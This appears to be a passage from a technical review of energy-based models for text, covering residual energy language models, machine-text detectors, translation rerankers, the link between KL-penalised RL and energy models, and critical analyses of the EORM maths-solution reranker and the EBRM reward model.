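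Taking the lowest-energy text instead of resampling would select the text whose probability the language model most underestimates, because the residual energy is lowest where p_data is largest relative to p_LM. That text may still be one that people rarely write. The most probable text under the corrected model is the one that minimises E − log p_LM.

One can also generate text token by token, but each token's probability then depends on the average of exp(−E) over all possible continuations. The team tried this on a few examples, using 10,000 completions for each of 128 possible next words. After "a legally binding and", the base model gave "binding" a probability of 0.39 and "legally" 0.33. The energy correction lowered these to 0.18 and 0.17. Language models often produce repetitive text, and most of the highest-energy samples contained repetition.

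### Perplexity and human ratings

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts real text. It is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Computing it for a residual model requires Z(x), the average of exp(−E) over the language model's own samples. The team estimated log Z(x) from 100,000 samples, using one formula that comes out slightly low on average and another that comes out slightly high. Both properties hold only for large samples. At the final token, where exact values can be computed by trying the whole vocabulary, the estimates agreed closely with them.

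These are the test results with a 24-layer base model, on news articles and on fiction:

| Model | Parameters | News | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 203M | 14.89 | 18.14 |
| Base plus a second language model | 203M + 203M | 14.89 | 18.17 |
| One larger language model | 408M | 13.92 | 18.24 |
| Base plus left-to-right energy | 203M + 203M | 13.81–13.82 | 17.46–17.48 |
| Base plus bidirectional energy | 203M + 203M | 12.38–12.42 | not reported |
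| Base plus larger bidirectional energy, pretrained on outside text | 203M + 355M | 12.10–12.16 | 15.17–15.22 |

The second and fourth rows come closest to a controlled test of the energy formulation. Both add a network of the same size and architecture to a fixed base model. In the second row, that network adjusts each token's probability, and in the fourth it scores the whole text. Scoring the whole text was better by about one point on news and 0.7 on books.

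The left-to-right energy, though, gained only 0.1 on news and 0.8 on books over a single language model with the same total number of parameters. In the 12-layer versions, it gained less than 0.2 on news and nothing on books. The team suggests that training the residual model's two halves separately hurts its performance.

On news, most of the improvement came from the bidirectional network, which lowered perplexity from 13.8 to 12.4 at equal size. This network was also pretrained differently, though on the same corpus. Any model that scores finished text, including a plain classifier, can get the same benefit from a bidirectional network, unlike a language model that predicts each token from the earlier ones.

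Human evaluation gave similar results. For each of 333 news openings, crowd workers chose the better of two continuations, each from a different model. With the largest bidirectional energy network, the residual model beat the 12-layer base model on 58.9% of openings. It won on 56.3% with a smaller bidirectional network and on 52.9% with the left-to-right one, which is not significantly different from chance (p = 0.16). The larger plain language model also had no clear lead over the base model, although its perplexity was two points lower. Human text beat the strongest residual model on 55.2% of openings.

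The residual models selected from 10,000 candidates, while the baselines generated one continuation each, and no baseline used a different selector on the same pool. This gap is less serious because the left-to-right energy also had 10,000 candidates and produced no significant gain. A large pool was therefore not enough by itself, and the kind of network used for selection mattered a lot.

As an automatic check, the team ran the output through a separate detector trained on other generators. The detector classified 17.8% of the base model's samples as human-written, compared with 31.8% of the residual model's. The selection therefore removed some faults common to language models in general, although the detector still identified about two thirds of the residual model's samples as machine-generated.

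### Unseen generators and corpora

The energy must work on text from other language models to be useful beyond one. The team tested this by measuring its accuracy at distinguishing real text from generated text, with equal numbers of both, so chance is 50%. Even in the easiest setting, the test generator came from a different training run than the generator that supplied the negatives.

In that setting, a left-to-right transformer reached 91.7% on books, 88.4% on news and 76.4% on Wikipedia. A linear model that only sums per-token scores stayed below 60%. Scoring by the generator's own log-probability gave 57.1%, 50.8% and 50.5%, respectively. A language model's likelihood is thus nearly useless for detecting the model's own output, and the extra network supplies information that the likelihood lacks.

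Detectors lost relatively little accuracy when the generator's architecture changed. A detector trained on output from a small transformer was 87.9% accurate on such output and 86.5% accurate on output from a convolutional network. The drop was larger for a detector trained on the convolutional network's output, from 92.9% on that output to 81.2% on the transformer's.

Changing the corpus reduced accuracy much more. A detector trained on books scored 63.5% on news and 59.1% on Wikipedia. Training on all three corpora restored accuracy to 90.4% on books, 88.5% on news and 80.9% on Wikipedia, where it did better than training on Wikipedia alone. But every test corpus was also a training corpus, so this result shows the value of broad data and provides little evidence of generalisation to new domains.

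The hardest test used text from OpenAI's GPT-2 models, which had learned from web pages. The bidirectional detector had not trained on GPT-2's output or on that web text. On text sampled only from GPT-2's most likely tokens, its accuracy fell from 93.3% for the smallest model to 79.2% for the largest. On text sampled without that restriction, accuracy was between 55% and 66%. A simple word-frequency classifier trained on GPT-2's own output did better in every case, which the team took as a sign that matching the training domain matters more than model complexity. Fine-tuning the large detector on the smallest GPT-2's text raised its accuracy on the largest model's text to over 90%.

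*Real or Fake?* reports that detectors transfer well between architectures but less well to a much larger generator. On news from a generator seven times the size of the one used in training, accuracy was about 65% for both the left-to-right and the bidirectional detector, compared with 88.5% and 94.1% for the training-size generator. Anyone who upgrades the language model may therefore have to retrain the energy function.

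The energies failed on text that no language model would write. Random tokens got lower energies than real text, so the detector rated them as more likely to be human-written. Replacing words in real passages, or swapping neighbouring ones, also lowered the energy on average. In one example, the team used gradients to pick five replacement words in a generated biography of an actor. The edited version contained phrases like "After Health with a degree in edited", yet its energy fell from 0.77 to 0.00, below the genuine biography's 0.25, while the language model's perplexity for the passage rose from 21 to 117.

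This happens because the loss treats real and generated text symmetrically, so a network can succeed by learning the features of either one, and generated text is simpler. A network that learns the features of generated text then assigns low energy to anything without them. This does no harm in the corrected distribution, because p_LM is tiny for nonsense, and little harm in reranking, where every candidate comes from the language model. However, the residual energy can't serve as a general measure of text quality. The base model also limits the method. If it is poor, the classifier has an easy task and learns little, and good candidates are too rare to find.

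### Translation rerankers with and without the energy name

Translation is a more demanding use for energy rerankers, since a fluent sentence can be the wrong translation. Translation models are usually trained to maximise the likelihood of a human reference translation, but researchers commonly score their output by BLEU, which measures how much its word sequences overlap with the reference on a scale from 0 to 100. *Energy-Based Reranking* (Bhattacharyya et al., 2020) addresses this mismatch.

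"Energy-Based Reranking: Improving Neural Machine Translation Using Energy-Based Models" (Bhattacharyya et al., 2021) sampled 100 candidates per source sentence from a translation model. It then trained an energy model on pairs of candidates, using a margin ranking loss to give the one with the higher BLEU score the lower energy. At test time, when there is no reference translation to compute BLEU against, the system keeps the candidate with the lowest energy. Reranking improved on the translation model by about 4 BLEU points for German to English, about 3 for Sinhala to English and a little over 1 for English to German. The energy model worked better when it read the source sentence along with the translation.

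They also trained a version of the energy model by noise-contrastive estimation, as in the residual models, and it did worse than the version whose training labels matched the reranking task. This fits the mathematics, because noise-contrastive estimation trains the energy to separate human translations from machine ones, whereas the reranker has to order machine translations by quality.

Lee, Auli and Ranzato (2021), in *Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation*, built a similar system but did not call its score an energy. A pretrained multilingual transformer with 270 million parameters takes the source and one candidate as input, and a small head outputs a score. A softmax converts the scores of 50 candidates into probabilities, and training moves these towards target probabilities computed from BLEU. To compute the targets, they rescale BLEU so that the best candidate in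 the pool gets 1 and the worst gets 0, divide by 0.5, and apply a softmax. The best candidate's target probability is therefore exp(2), or about 7.4, times the worst one's.

With E = −o, those shares are a Boltzmann distribution over the pool, and the loss is the listwise softmax with graded labels. At test time, Lee and colleagues add the translation model's log-probability to o, with tuned weights, and pick the candidate with the highest total. Apart from the weights, this total is −E + log p_LM, which ranks candidates by their probability under a residual model. The "discriminative" reranker is therefore closer to the residual formula than a system that ranks by energy alone.

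Here are its BLEU scores on the test sets. Beam search, the usual way to decode a translation model, keeps several likely partial translations at each step. Noisy-channel reranking combines the translation model with a language model and a model that translates from the target language back to the source. The oracle picks the candidate with the best BLEU in each pool.

| Direction | Beam search | Noisy channel | Discriminative reranker | Both rerankers | Oracle |
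|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 27.7 | 30.9 | 31.5 | 31.8 | 37.4 |
| English to German | 26.6 | 29.1 | 29.0 | 29.7 | 35.9 |
| English to Tamil | 6.0 | 6.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
| Russian to English | 34.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 | 37.3 | 47.0 |

The reranker closed about 40% of the gap to the oracle for German to English and 11% for English to Tamil, where the translation model was weak. The difference was less clear in human ratings than in BLEU. Raters compared the combined system with beam search on 750 German sentences and found it better on 149, worse on 82 and about equal on the rest. Compared with noisy-channel reranking, it was better on 123 and worse on 108.

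The reported gains don't show which of the two translation systems is better, because the systems used different datasets and base models, and one drew random samples while the other used beam search. Lee and colleagues describe both systems as extensions of the residual work and note that the energy reranker was not compared with noisy-channel reranking. Neither paper isolated the effect of the loss, which would require training the same network on the same candidates with both losses.

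Lee and colleagues varied other parts of their system on German to English validation data, where the full version scored 27.6. Leaving out the extra training sentences, which they made by translating English text back into German, lowered the score by 2.0 points. Starting from random weights lowered it by 0.8, as did replacing the bidirectional network with one that processes the translation left to right. Training on raw BLEU instead of the rescaled version had the smallest effect, a drop of 0.4. The gain over beam search rose from 1.4 points with 5 candidates to 3.4 with 200. When the translation model was also trained on the extra sentences, the gain at 50 candidates shrank from 2.9 points to 1.5.

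Researchers then applied energy models for text to other tasks. *Entriever* (2025), which uses one to retrieve knowledge for dialogue systems, lists later work on pretraining, calibrated language understanding and speech recognition. Good negatives still mattered in speech synthesis, where earlier work had found noise-contrastive training sensitive to the quality of the noisy examples, according to *Score-Based Training for Energy-Based TTS Models* (2025).

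### The reward model as a negative energy

The residual formula also turned up in preference tuning, where few people were thinking about energies. In the standard recipe, a reward model scores a language model's outputs, and reinforcement learning changes the language model π to raise the average reward. A penalty keeps it close to the original model, π_ref. For one prompt, the objective is

J(π) = the average over outputs of π of [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

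The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence from π to π_ref, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Now define

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r = β log(π* / π_ref) + β log Z(x). Put this into J, and π_ref drops out:

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, so J is highest when the remaining KL divergence is zero, which happens only when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the result to control theory papers by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and concludes that the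 language model literature largely rediscovered it.

*A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) states that, with E = −r/β, the ideal policy π* is a residual energy model whose base is π_ref. This equivalence holds for any reward function as long as Z(x) is finite, so an existing reward model acts as a negative energy without retraining. Z(x) absorbs the unknown constant c(x) that pairwise training leaves in the reward.

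The real-or-generated classifier is a special case. When its logit is the reward and β is 1, π* is the distribution of human text in the ideal limit. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (2025) makes the same translation in the other direction, defining a reward as log p − log q and showing that it equals −E/β plus a constant. A reward trained on preferences gives a different target, which makes preferred outputs more common than in π_ref, whether or not people often write them.

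Unlike in best-of-N, the scale of the reward now matters. If one answer is a thousand times less likely than another under π_ref, it needs a reward advantage of β × log 1000, or about 6.9β, to become equally likely. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) uses this trade-off to explain why behaviour can change suddenly during tuning, when a reward gap passes the threshold. An answer with zero probability under π_ref stays at zero whatever its reward.

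Korbak and colleagues separate the choice of the target π* from the method of approximating it. Reinforcement learning approximates it by changing the model's weights, while sampling methods leave them unchanged. Importance resampling, for example, draws answers from π_ref, weights them by exp(r/β) and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. In the earlier pool of four, energies of −1, 0, 0 and 1 correspond to rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1. The best candidate has a probability of 0.53 at β = 1 and 0.96 at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, resampling becomes best-of-N. Similarly, the ideal policy for reinforcement learning with no penalty puts all its probability on the highest-reward output in the whole space of texts.

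The separation also helps diagnose a reranker that performs badly. Either the reward gives the wrong answers high scores, or it is sound but the pool is too small to contain the answers it would score highly.

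## The Energy Outcome Reward Model for mathematical solutions

A program with an answer key can label millions of sampled maths solutions without human raters. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on such labels, the Energy Outcome Reward Model (EORM), in *Learning to Rank Chain-of-Thought*. EORM scores a pool of step-by-step solutions, or chains of thought, that a language model has already produced, and selects one.

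One training example asks how many vertical asymptotes the graph of y = 2 / (x² + x − 6) has. These are the places where the curve shoots off to infinity because the denominator is zero. The sampled solution factors the denominator into (x + 3)(x − 2), finds the zeros −3 and 2, checks that neither cancels against the numerator, and answers 2. This matches the key, so the solution's label is 1. EORM computes its energy in three steps:

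1. It joins the problem and the solution into one text, cuts the text into tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer, and puts a special marker in front.
2. A transformer encoder with two layers reads up to 4,096 tokens at once and computes a vector for each.
3. A small network takes the marker's vector and returns a single number, the energy.

The system does this for every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest energy.

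Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to pairs of one correct and one wrong solution to the same problem. The network needs to process each solution only once, however many pairs it belongs to, so 400 correct and 600 wrong solutions to a problem give 240,000 pairs from 1,000 forward passes. EORM averages the loss over each problem's pairs, so problems with more pairs don't get more weight.

Training skips problems whose solutions are all correct or all wrong, because they provide no pairs of a correct and a wrong solution. Jiang and colleagues prove that skipping them doesn't change the direction of the average gradient, but this holds only because they define the loss on such problems as zero.

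In Lambert's terms, EORM is a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on preferences derived from an answer key, so any advantage over other reward models would have to come from the data, the loss or the network size.

### Fifteen million solutions to fifteen thousand problems

The solutions came from five small open models from 2023 and 2024, all far weaker than current ones: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, DeepSeekMath 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Jiang and colleagues gave them the training problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a set of harder competition problems, and kept every attempt, right or wrong. This produced about 14.96 million labeled solutions, more than six times as many examples as the largest other maths dataset they list.

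Those other datasets mostly contain newly written problems, though, while EORM's has many solutions to a fixed set of problems. The two training sets contain about 15,000 problems between them, so the average is about 1,000 solutions per problem. (The paper's stated 256 candidates per training problem don't add up to this total. They would give 3.8 million solutions, or 19 million if each of the five generators wrote 256.)

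Training on a thousand attempts per problem exposes the scorer to many kinds of error, and rarely leaves a problem without both a correct and an incorrect solution to pair. It helps less with kinds of problem that are missing from the training sets. Outcome labels work equally well for a cross-entropy verifier, so any ordinary classifier could also benefit from a dataset this large.

Mixing solutions from different generators could let a scorer predict correctness by recognising which model wrote a solution, without assessing the mathematics. On GSM8K, for example, Llama 2's accuracy is 14.6% and Qwen 2.5's is 89.5%. Suppose each of the five generators supplies a fifth of the solutions to each problem, all problems are equally hard, and the pairs mix generators freely. A scorer that ranked solutions only by their generator's accuracy, and guessed when both came from the same generator, would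 put 80% of GSM8K pairs and 78% of MATH pairs in the right order.

This shortcut doesn't help at test time, because all the candidates in a pool come from the same generator, and a scorer that relied on it alone would have to choose at random. EORM does much better than chance in the main results, so it must have learned more than how to tell generators apart. But with mixed pairs, much of the training signal may still come from differences that don't matter for selection. Restricting each pair to solutions from one generator would fix this, but it would leave more math problems without any pairs.

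Training ran for 50 passes over the data, with a fifth of it set aside for validation, and took about 36 hours on four Nvidia H100 GPUs. That time excludes generating the solutions, which also required a range of large GPUs.

### 55 million parameters or 609 million

The abstract of the first version, from May 2025, calls EORM lightweight but doesn't give a parameter count. A later abstract gives 55 million parameters and says the model is over 127 times smaller than typical reward models, which implies that a typical one has about 7 billion. *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning* (Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues, 2026) repeats the parameter count in its description of EORM.

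The paper's own table of hyperparameters gives a different result. It lists two encoder layers, a width of 4,096 (the length of each token's vector), a feed-forward part four times as wide, and the GPT-2 tokenizer, with its 50,257 tokens. The model's size can be estimated from these numbers.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector, so the embedding table has 50,257 × width parameters. The attention part of a layer has four square matrices with width² parameters each. The feed-forward part has two matrices with 4 × width² each. Each layer therefore has 12 × width² parameters, apart from some small terms.

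| Part | Width 4,096 | Width 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 206 million | 39 million |
| Two encoder layers | 403 million | 14 million |
| Total | 609 million | 53 million |

At a width of 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2, learned position vectors for 4,096 tokens would add another 3 million parameters, for a total of about 56 million. So the claimed 55 million fits a width of 768, while the table's width of 4,096 gives a model about eleven times as large. The table also lists 4,096 as the maximum sequence length, so someone may have entered that number twice by mistake.

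The training time also suggests that the smaller network was used. Suppose 12 million solutions, averaging 250 tokens each with the problem included, went through the network 50 times. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, leaving out the embeddings, the wide network would have needed about 70% of the four GPUs' theoretical peak for the full 36 hours, and the narrow network less than 3%. Training runs rarely get near 70%. This is only supporting evidence, because the average length is a guess and training may have stopped early. Counting the parameters in a saved copy of the model would show which network was used.

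Both versions of EORM are much smaller than a 7-billion-parameter reward model, but even the smaller one, with 127 times fewer parameters, reduces total computation by far less than that because the generator does most of the computation. Llama 3 8B needs about 16 billion operations to write one token. To process that token, the 55-million-parameter EORM needs about 0.2% as many operations, the 609-million-parameter version about 5%, and a 7-billion-parameter scorer nearly 90%. Replacing the largest scorer with the smallest therefore cuts total computation by a little under half. The reduction in time is probably smaller, since a scorer processes all the tokens of a solution in parallel while the generator writes them one at a time.

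The model's small size also has little to do with energies. In *Tiny Reward Models*, Pan (2025) trained encoder reward models with as few as 400 million parameters that rival models over 175 times larger on reasoning and safety preferences. Pan credits the choice of prompts, freezing some layers, and training small added matrices instead of all the weights. Lee and colleagues' translation reranker had 270 million parameters and was not called an energy model.

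EORM is surprisingly shallow, with only two layers. No widely used pretrained encoder matches that depth, so the network apparently started from random weights and learned all its English and arithmetic from the labeled solutions. At a width of 768, the vocabulary table accounts for nearly three quarters of its parameters. The remaining parameters seem unlikely to be enough to recalculate a long derivation. The network could more plausibly learn which phrases, formats and lengths go with correct answers, and which combinations of steps tend to go wrong.

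### 256 samples against one answer

For the main experiment, each generator wrote 256 solutions to every GSM8K and MATH test problem, again at temperature 0.7, and EORM picked one. Jiang and colleagues compare the resulting accuracy with that of the generator alone and that of models that other teams fine-tuned from the same generator for mathematics. The table gives the strongest of these fine-tuned models for each benchmark.

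| Generator | GSM8K alone | GSM8K with EORM | Best fine-tuned rival | MATH alone | MATH with EORM | Best fine-tuned rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.6 | 75.6 | 73.2 | 2.5 | 21.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.9 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 12.9 | 48.8 | 55.4 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 64.2 | 84.2 | 88.2 | 36.2 | 58.7 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 90.7 | 90.3 | 28.9 | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5 | 92.8 | none listed | 63.4 | 65.8 | none listed |

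EORM's headline result is with Llama 3 8B, which it raises to 90.7% on GSM8K and 63.7% on MATH. Fine-tuned rivals beat EORM on MATH with Mistral and on GSM8K with DeepSeekMath, although the original table's caption describes it as the best method across models. Some of its leads are also tiny. On GSM8K, its 0.4-point lead over the best Llama 3 rival amounts to about five of the 1,319 test problems.

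A more important imbalance in the comparison is the number of attempts. Other teams reported the competing accuracies for their own models, which normally answer each problem once, whereas EORM chooses from 256 solutions per problem. A fine-tuned model takes more computation to train but far less to run. The two approaches could also be combined, with WizardMath, the fine-tuned model that reaches 90.3% with Llama 3, generating 256 solutions and EORM choosing among them. The table doesn't include this combination, so readers can't tell from it how much of EORM's result comes from good selection and how much from having 256 attempts.

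A majority vote over the same 256 solutions would be the simplest way to find out, since it needs only the samples. Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time and gives its most common wrong answer 10% of the time. Out of 256 samples, about 102 will have the correct answer and about 26 the most common wrong one, so the vote is practically certain to be right. On a benchmark made up of such problems, accuracy would rise from 40% to nearly 100% without a scorer. Real benchmarks also contain problems like the three pens, where the most common answer is wrong, and a scorer can improve on the vote for those.

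Jiang and colleagues don't report majority-vote or oracle accuracy on these pools. Without the oracle accuracy, it is impossible to tell what share of the available correct answers EORM found. They say that self-consistency takes a lot of compute because it needs many samples, and argue that EORM can reach high accuracy with fewer. In their plots, accuracy generally rises with the number of samples, often with strong gains at moderate numbers, but a claim about compute would also require the same curve for majority voting. The later abstract claims that EORM matches or exceeds best-of-N sampling that uses much more compute. Picking the lowest energy out of 256 is itself best-of-N, so such a comparison has to specify the other scorer and its number of samples.

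The other control Jiang and colleagues don't report is the same two-layer encoder trained with binary cross-entropy on the same 15 million labels and used to choose from the same pools. Without it, their results can't show that pairwise energies beat an ordinary classifier. The earlier derivation showed that both losses have the same ideal ranking, so any difference would come from limited data and from how training uses the network's capacity. At the reported speed, the extra run would take roughly another 36 hours on four GPUs.

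EORM adds 34.8 points to Llama 3 on MATH but only 2.4 to Qwen 2.5, even though Qwen still gets more than a third of the problems wrong and has 256 attempts at each. One possible explanation is that Qwen's remaining errors are subtle mistakes in fluent solutions, which are hard to detect. Many failures of the weaker generators may be easier to spot, such as text that wanders off topic or never states an answer, and a small encoder could learn to reject those quickly. The results in the table are also consistent with other explanations, such as a difference in how the generators' own accuracies were measured. Sorting the rejected solutions by type of error would help distinguish between them.

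Plots of the energies for Llama 3 show correct and wrong solutions forming fairly distinct groups. If each plot combines many problems, this is weaker evidence that the model can tell correct solutions from wrong ones. Most correct solutions come from easy problems and most wrong ones from hard problems, so a scorer that only recognised easy problems would also produce two groups, even though it couldn't help choose between answers to the same problem.

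### Generators that EORM never trained on

In practice, a scorer has to keep working when someone replaces the language model. To test this, Jiang and colleagues trained a separate EORM for each of the five generators, using only solutions from the other four. Each EORM then chose among 256 solutions from the generator left out of its training. The last column for each benchmark shows the held-out EORM's gain over the generator alone, as a percentage of the standard EORM's gain.

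| Generator | GSM8K, held out | GSM8K, included | Gain kept | MATH, held out | MATH, included | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38.5 | 75.6 | 39% | 7.8 | 21.8 | 27% |
| Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 91.0 | 69% | 23.0 | 48.8 | 28% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 81.6 | 84.2 | 87% | 41.7 | 58.7 | 24% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.6 | 90.7 | 0% | 51.6 | 63.7 | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 90.2 | 92.8 | 21% | 63.8 | 65.8 | 17% |

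Some of the gain transfers. The held-out version improves on the generator alone in nine of the ten cases, raising Llama 3 from 28.9% to 51.6% on MATH, but in seven of the ten it keeps less than half of the gain.

The exception is Llama 3 on GSM8K, where the held-out version scores 76.6%, the same as Llama 3 alone. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a large improvement, from 42.9% to 76.6%, but in their table, 42.9% is Mistral's accuracy. The identical 76.6% scores could be a coincidence or another copying error.

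The same test is more informative on new benchmarks, because neither version was trained on their problems. After training only on GSM8K and MATH, EORM chose among 64 solutions to each problem from the American competitions AIME 2024 and AMC, and from the maths sections of the SAT and the Gaokao, the Chinese university entrance exam.

| Generator and selector | AIME 2024 | AMC | SAT | Gaokao | Average |
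|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 alone | 3.3 | 19.3 | 77.3 | 48.7 | 37.2 |
| With EORM, Llama 3 held out | 6.7 | 20.5 | 82.3 | 52.6 | 40.5 |
| With EORM, Llama 3 included | 10.0 | 28.9 | 90.5 | 70.3 | 49.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 alone | 16.7 | 53.0 | 91.4 | 83.3 | 61.1 |
| With EORM, Qwen 2.5 held out | 26.7 | 54.2 | 92.3 | 84.5 | 64.4 |
| With EORM, Qwen 2.5 included | 43.3 | 68.7 | 96.4 | 88.9 | 74.3 |

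With either generator held out, the average rises by 3.3 points, about a quarter of the standard version's gain. Even this small gain depends on AIME, which has only 30 problems but counts as much as each of the other tests. Llama 3's rise on AIME from 3.3% to 6.7% reflects one more correct answer.

On benchmarks that neither version of EORM had trained on, the standard version, which had trained on the generator's solutions to other problems, beat the version trained without them by 9.4 points for Llama 3 and 9.9 for Qwen. Jiang and colleagues expected the standard version to do better because it had trained on examples of the generator's typical errors and style, and they take the held-out gains as evidence that EORM has learned general principles of mathematical reasoning. The size of the gap counts against that reading, since the performance of a scorer that mainly checked whether the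 steps follow from each other should depend little on which model wrote them. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning how a particular model writes when it is right and when it is wrong.

Holding out a generator also removes about a fifth of the training data, if the five contributed equally. The smaller training set alone probably doesn't explain a gap this large, since about 12 million solutions to the same problems remain. Removing a random fifth of the solutions across all five generators would test this. The real-or-generated detectors of Bakhtin and colleagues also lost accuracy on text from unfamiliar generators, though the drops were often smaller and the task was different.

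The gap also affects how EORM ranks against other methods on these benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues compare it with test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which tunes the generator on the test questions themselves and rewards answers that agree with the majority. With 64 samples per question for each method, TTRL averages 46.5% with Llama 3 and 73.5% with Qwen 2.5. The standard EORM beats it by 3.4 and 0.8 points, but the held-out EORM trails it by 6.0 and 9.1 points. TTRL is the closest method in these tests to a majority vote. Unlike EORM, it needs no answer key, but it has to update the generator's weights, which EORM does not.

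The dependence on familiar text is a modest problem for someone who uses one generator for a long time, because they can sample solutions from it, label them with an answer key and train a new scorer in a day or two. It is a bigger problem for a scorer meant to work with any language model, or with one that changes every few months. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a generator with a very different style may require retraining.

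### The case for pairwise energies

Jiang and colleagues argue for the energy formulation on the grounds that selection only requires ranking the candidates correctly, which is what a loss on energy differences trains the model to do. A model that predicts an absolute score must also get the scale right, which may take careful calibration. Under their definition, a model achieves perfect separation if, for each problem, every correct solution's energy is below some threshold and every wrong solution's energy is above it. Because the threshold can differ between problems, the definition allows for the additive constant that pairwise training leaves undetermined.

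They also point out that the loss concentrates on pairs the model ranks in the wrong order, and they expect its emphasis on relative order to make training more robust when a problem has far more wrong solutions than correct ones.

Both points are reasonable, but they favour pairwise losses over other losses, and any reward model can use a pairwise loss. The missing run would measure whether a pairwise loss beats cross-entropy for a two-layer encoder with 15 million examples.

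Because EORM trains on outcome labels, it needs neither the human raters used for preference-based reward models nor the step labels used for models that score each step. It is easier to train and more stable than reinforcement learning, but it only chooses among the generator's answers, while reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. Like an ordinary verifier, EORM also avoids the partition function and the slow sampling that is often required to train energy models that generate text.

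Jiang and colleagues mention the closest earlier method, the verifiers that the GSM8K team trained in 2021. They say EORM differs in its explicit energy framework and in its training on solutions from several language models. The held-out tests suggest that the choice of language models used to generate the training solutions has a large effect, but no experiment varies the energy framework separately.

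They acknowledge that EORM, like all rerankers, depends on the pool of solutions it is given, and that they have tested it only on mathematics. They leave for later tests on code and logic puzzles, and the calibration of energies into confidence estimates. They also plan to use the energy to decide how many more solutions to sample, and to add some supervision of individual steps.

Outcome labels mark a solution as correct even when it reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning, and step-level supervision could help with such cases. Jiang and colleagues suggest that EORM might still learn to give these solutions a higher energy, because the same kind of mistake usually leads to a wrong answer on other problems. Testing this would require solutions with correct final answers and separate labels for their reasoning.

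## An energy over reward values, added to an existing reward model

EORM uses its energy as the score, so a lower energy means a better solution. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) instead use an energy to choose the reward. Their Energy-Based Reward Model (EBRM) adds a small network to an already trained reward model, the base model. The network computes an energy E(e, r) from the base model's final hidden state for an answer, called its embedding e, and a possible reward r for that answer. The energy is low where r is a plausible reward. EBRM outputs the r with the lowest energy, and a higher r means a better answer. If an answer's energy is 2.1 at r = −1, 0.3 at r = 0.5 and 1.9 at r = 2, its new reward will be near 0.5.

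The corresponding Boltzmann distribution is

p(r | e) = exp(−E(e, r)) / Z(e)

Here the partition function covers the values of a single number instead of all possible texts, so a few hundred evenly spaced values of r would approximate it well. Z(e) differs between answers, which would normally make their energies incomparable. EBRM avoids this problem because it compares where the minima lie, not how deep they are. (Despite the similar name, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model*, tune the language model itself and add nothing to a reward model.)

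### Training on the base model's own scores

The smallest base model has 44 million parameters. Lochab and Zhang made it from a small Pythia language model by replacing the output layer with a scalar head. They trained it on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of instructions with pairs of answers, using preference labels from a 7-billion-parameter reward model. The energy network then learns from the same pairs:

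1. The base model processes every answer, and the program stores the embedding (512 numbers) and the reward.
2. The program drops every pair in which the rejected answer has the higher reward. This removes about 25% of the data.
3. For each remaining answer, it adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1.1 to the reward. The result is the positive example.
4. It draws 768 other reward values from a normal distribution centred on the base reward, with a standard deviation of 3.5. These are the negatives.
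5. The network learns to pick out the positive among the 769 values.

The loss is the ranking version of noise-contrastive estimation, with reward values in place of texts. The negatives cluster around the base reward, and the loss corrects for this by dividing by q, which here is their density. With a base reward of 1, for example, q is 1.9 times as high at a reward of 1.5 as at a reward of 5.

The noise in step 3 comes from NCE+, a variant of noise-contrastive estimation for regression with inaccurate labels. Lochab and Zhang use it because the base model's rewards may be wrong. They first tried maximum likelihood with an estimate of Z(e), but it was unstable or gave weaker results.

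At test time, a search looks for the r with the lowest energy. It starts at the base reward if that lies between −2 and 2, and otherwise at a random point in that range. It then takes up to 50 gradient steps toward lower energy. (The paper maximizes f = −E, which is equivalent.) After a step that brings no improvement, the step size drops to a tenth of its previous value, so a few such steps practically stop the search.

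### The ideal energy returns the base reward

The base reward is a linear function of the embedding, r = w·e, and the energy network receives the same embedding. Two answers with the same e therefore always have the same base reward, and for a given e, the positives vary only because of the added noise. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, noise-contrastive estimation recovers the distribution of the positives. That is a normal distribution around w·e with a variance of 0.1 × 3.5², or 1.225, which gives

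E(e, r) = (r − w·e)² / 2.45 + c(e)

The minimum is at r = w·e, so a perfectly trained EBRM would return the base model's own reward for every answer. Filtering can't change this, because it only determines which embeddings appear in the data, not their rewards.

Any improvement must therefore come from the network's imperfect fit or from the rule for choosing a starting point. An imperfect fit can be useful. Training randomly switches off half of the units after a layer (heavy dropout), which may smooth away some of the base model's errors. The paper, however, gives a different explanation.

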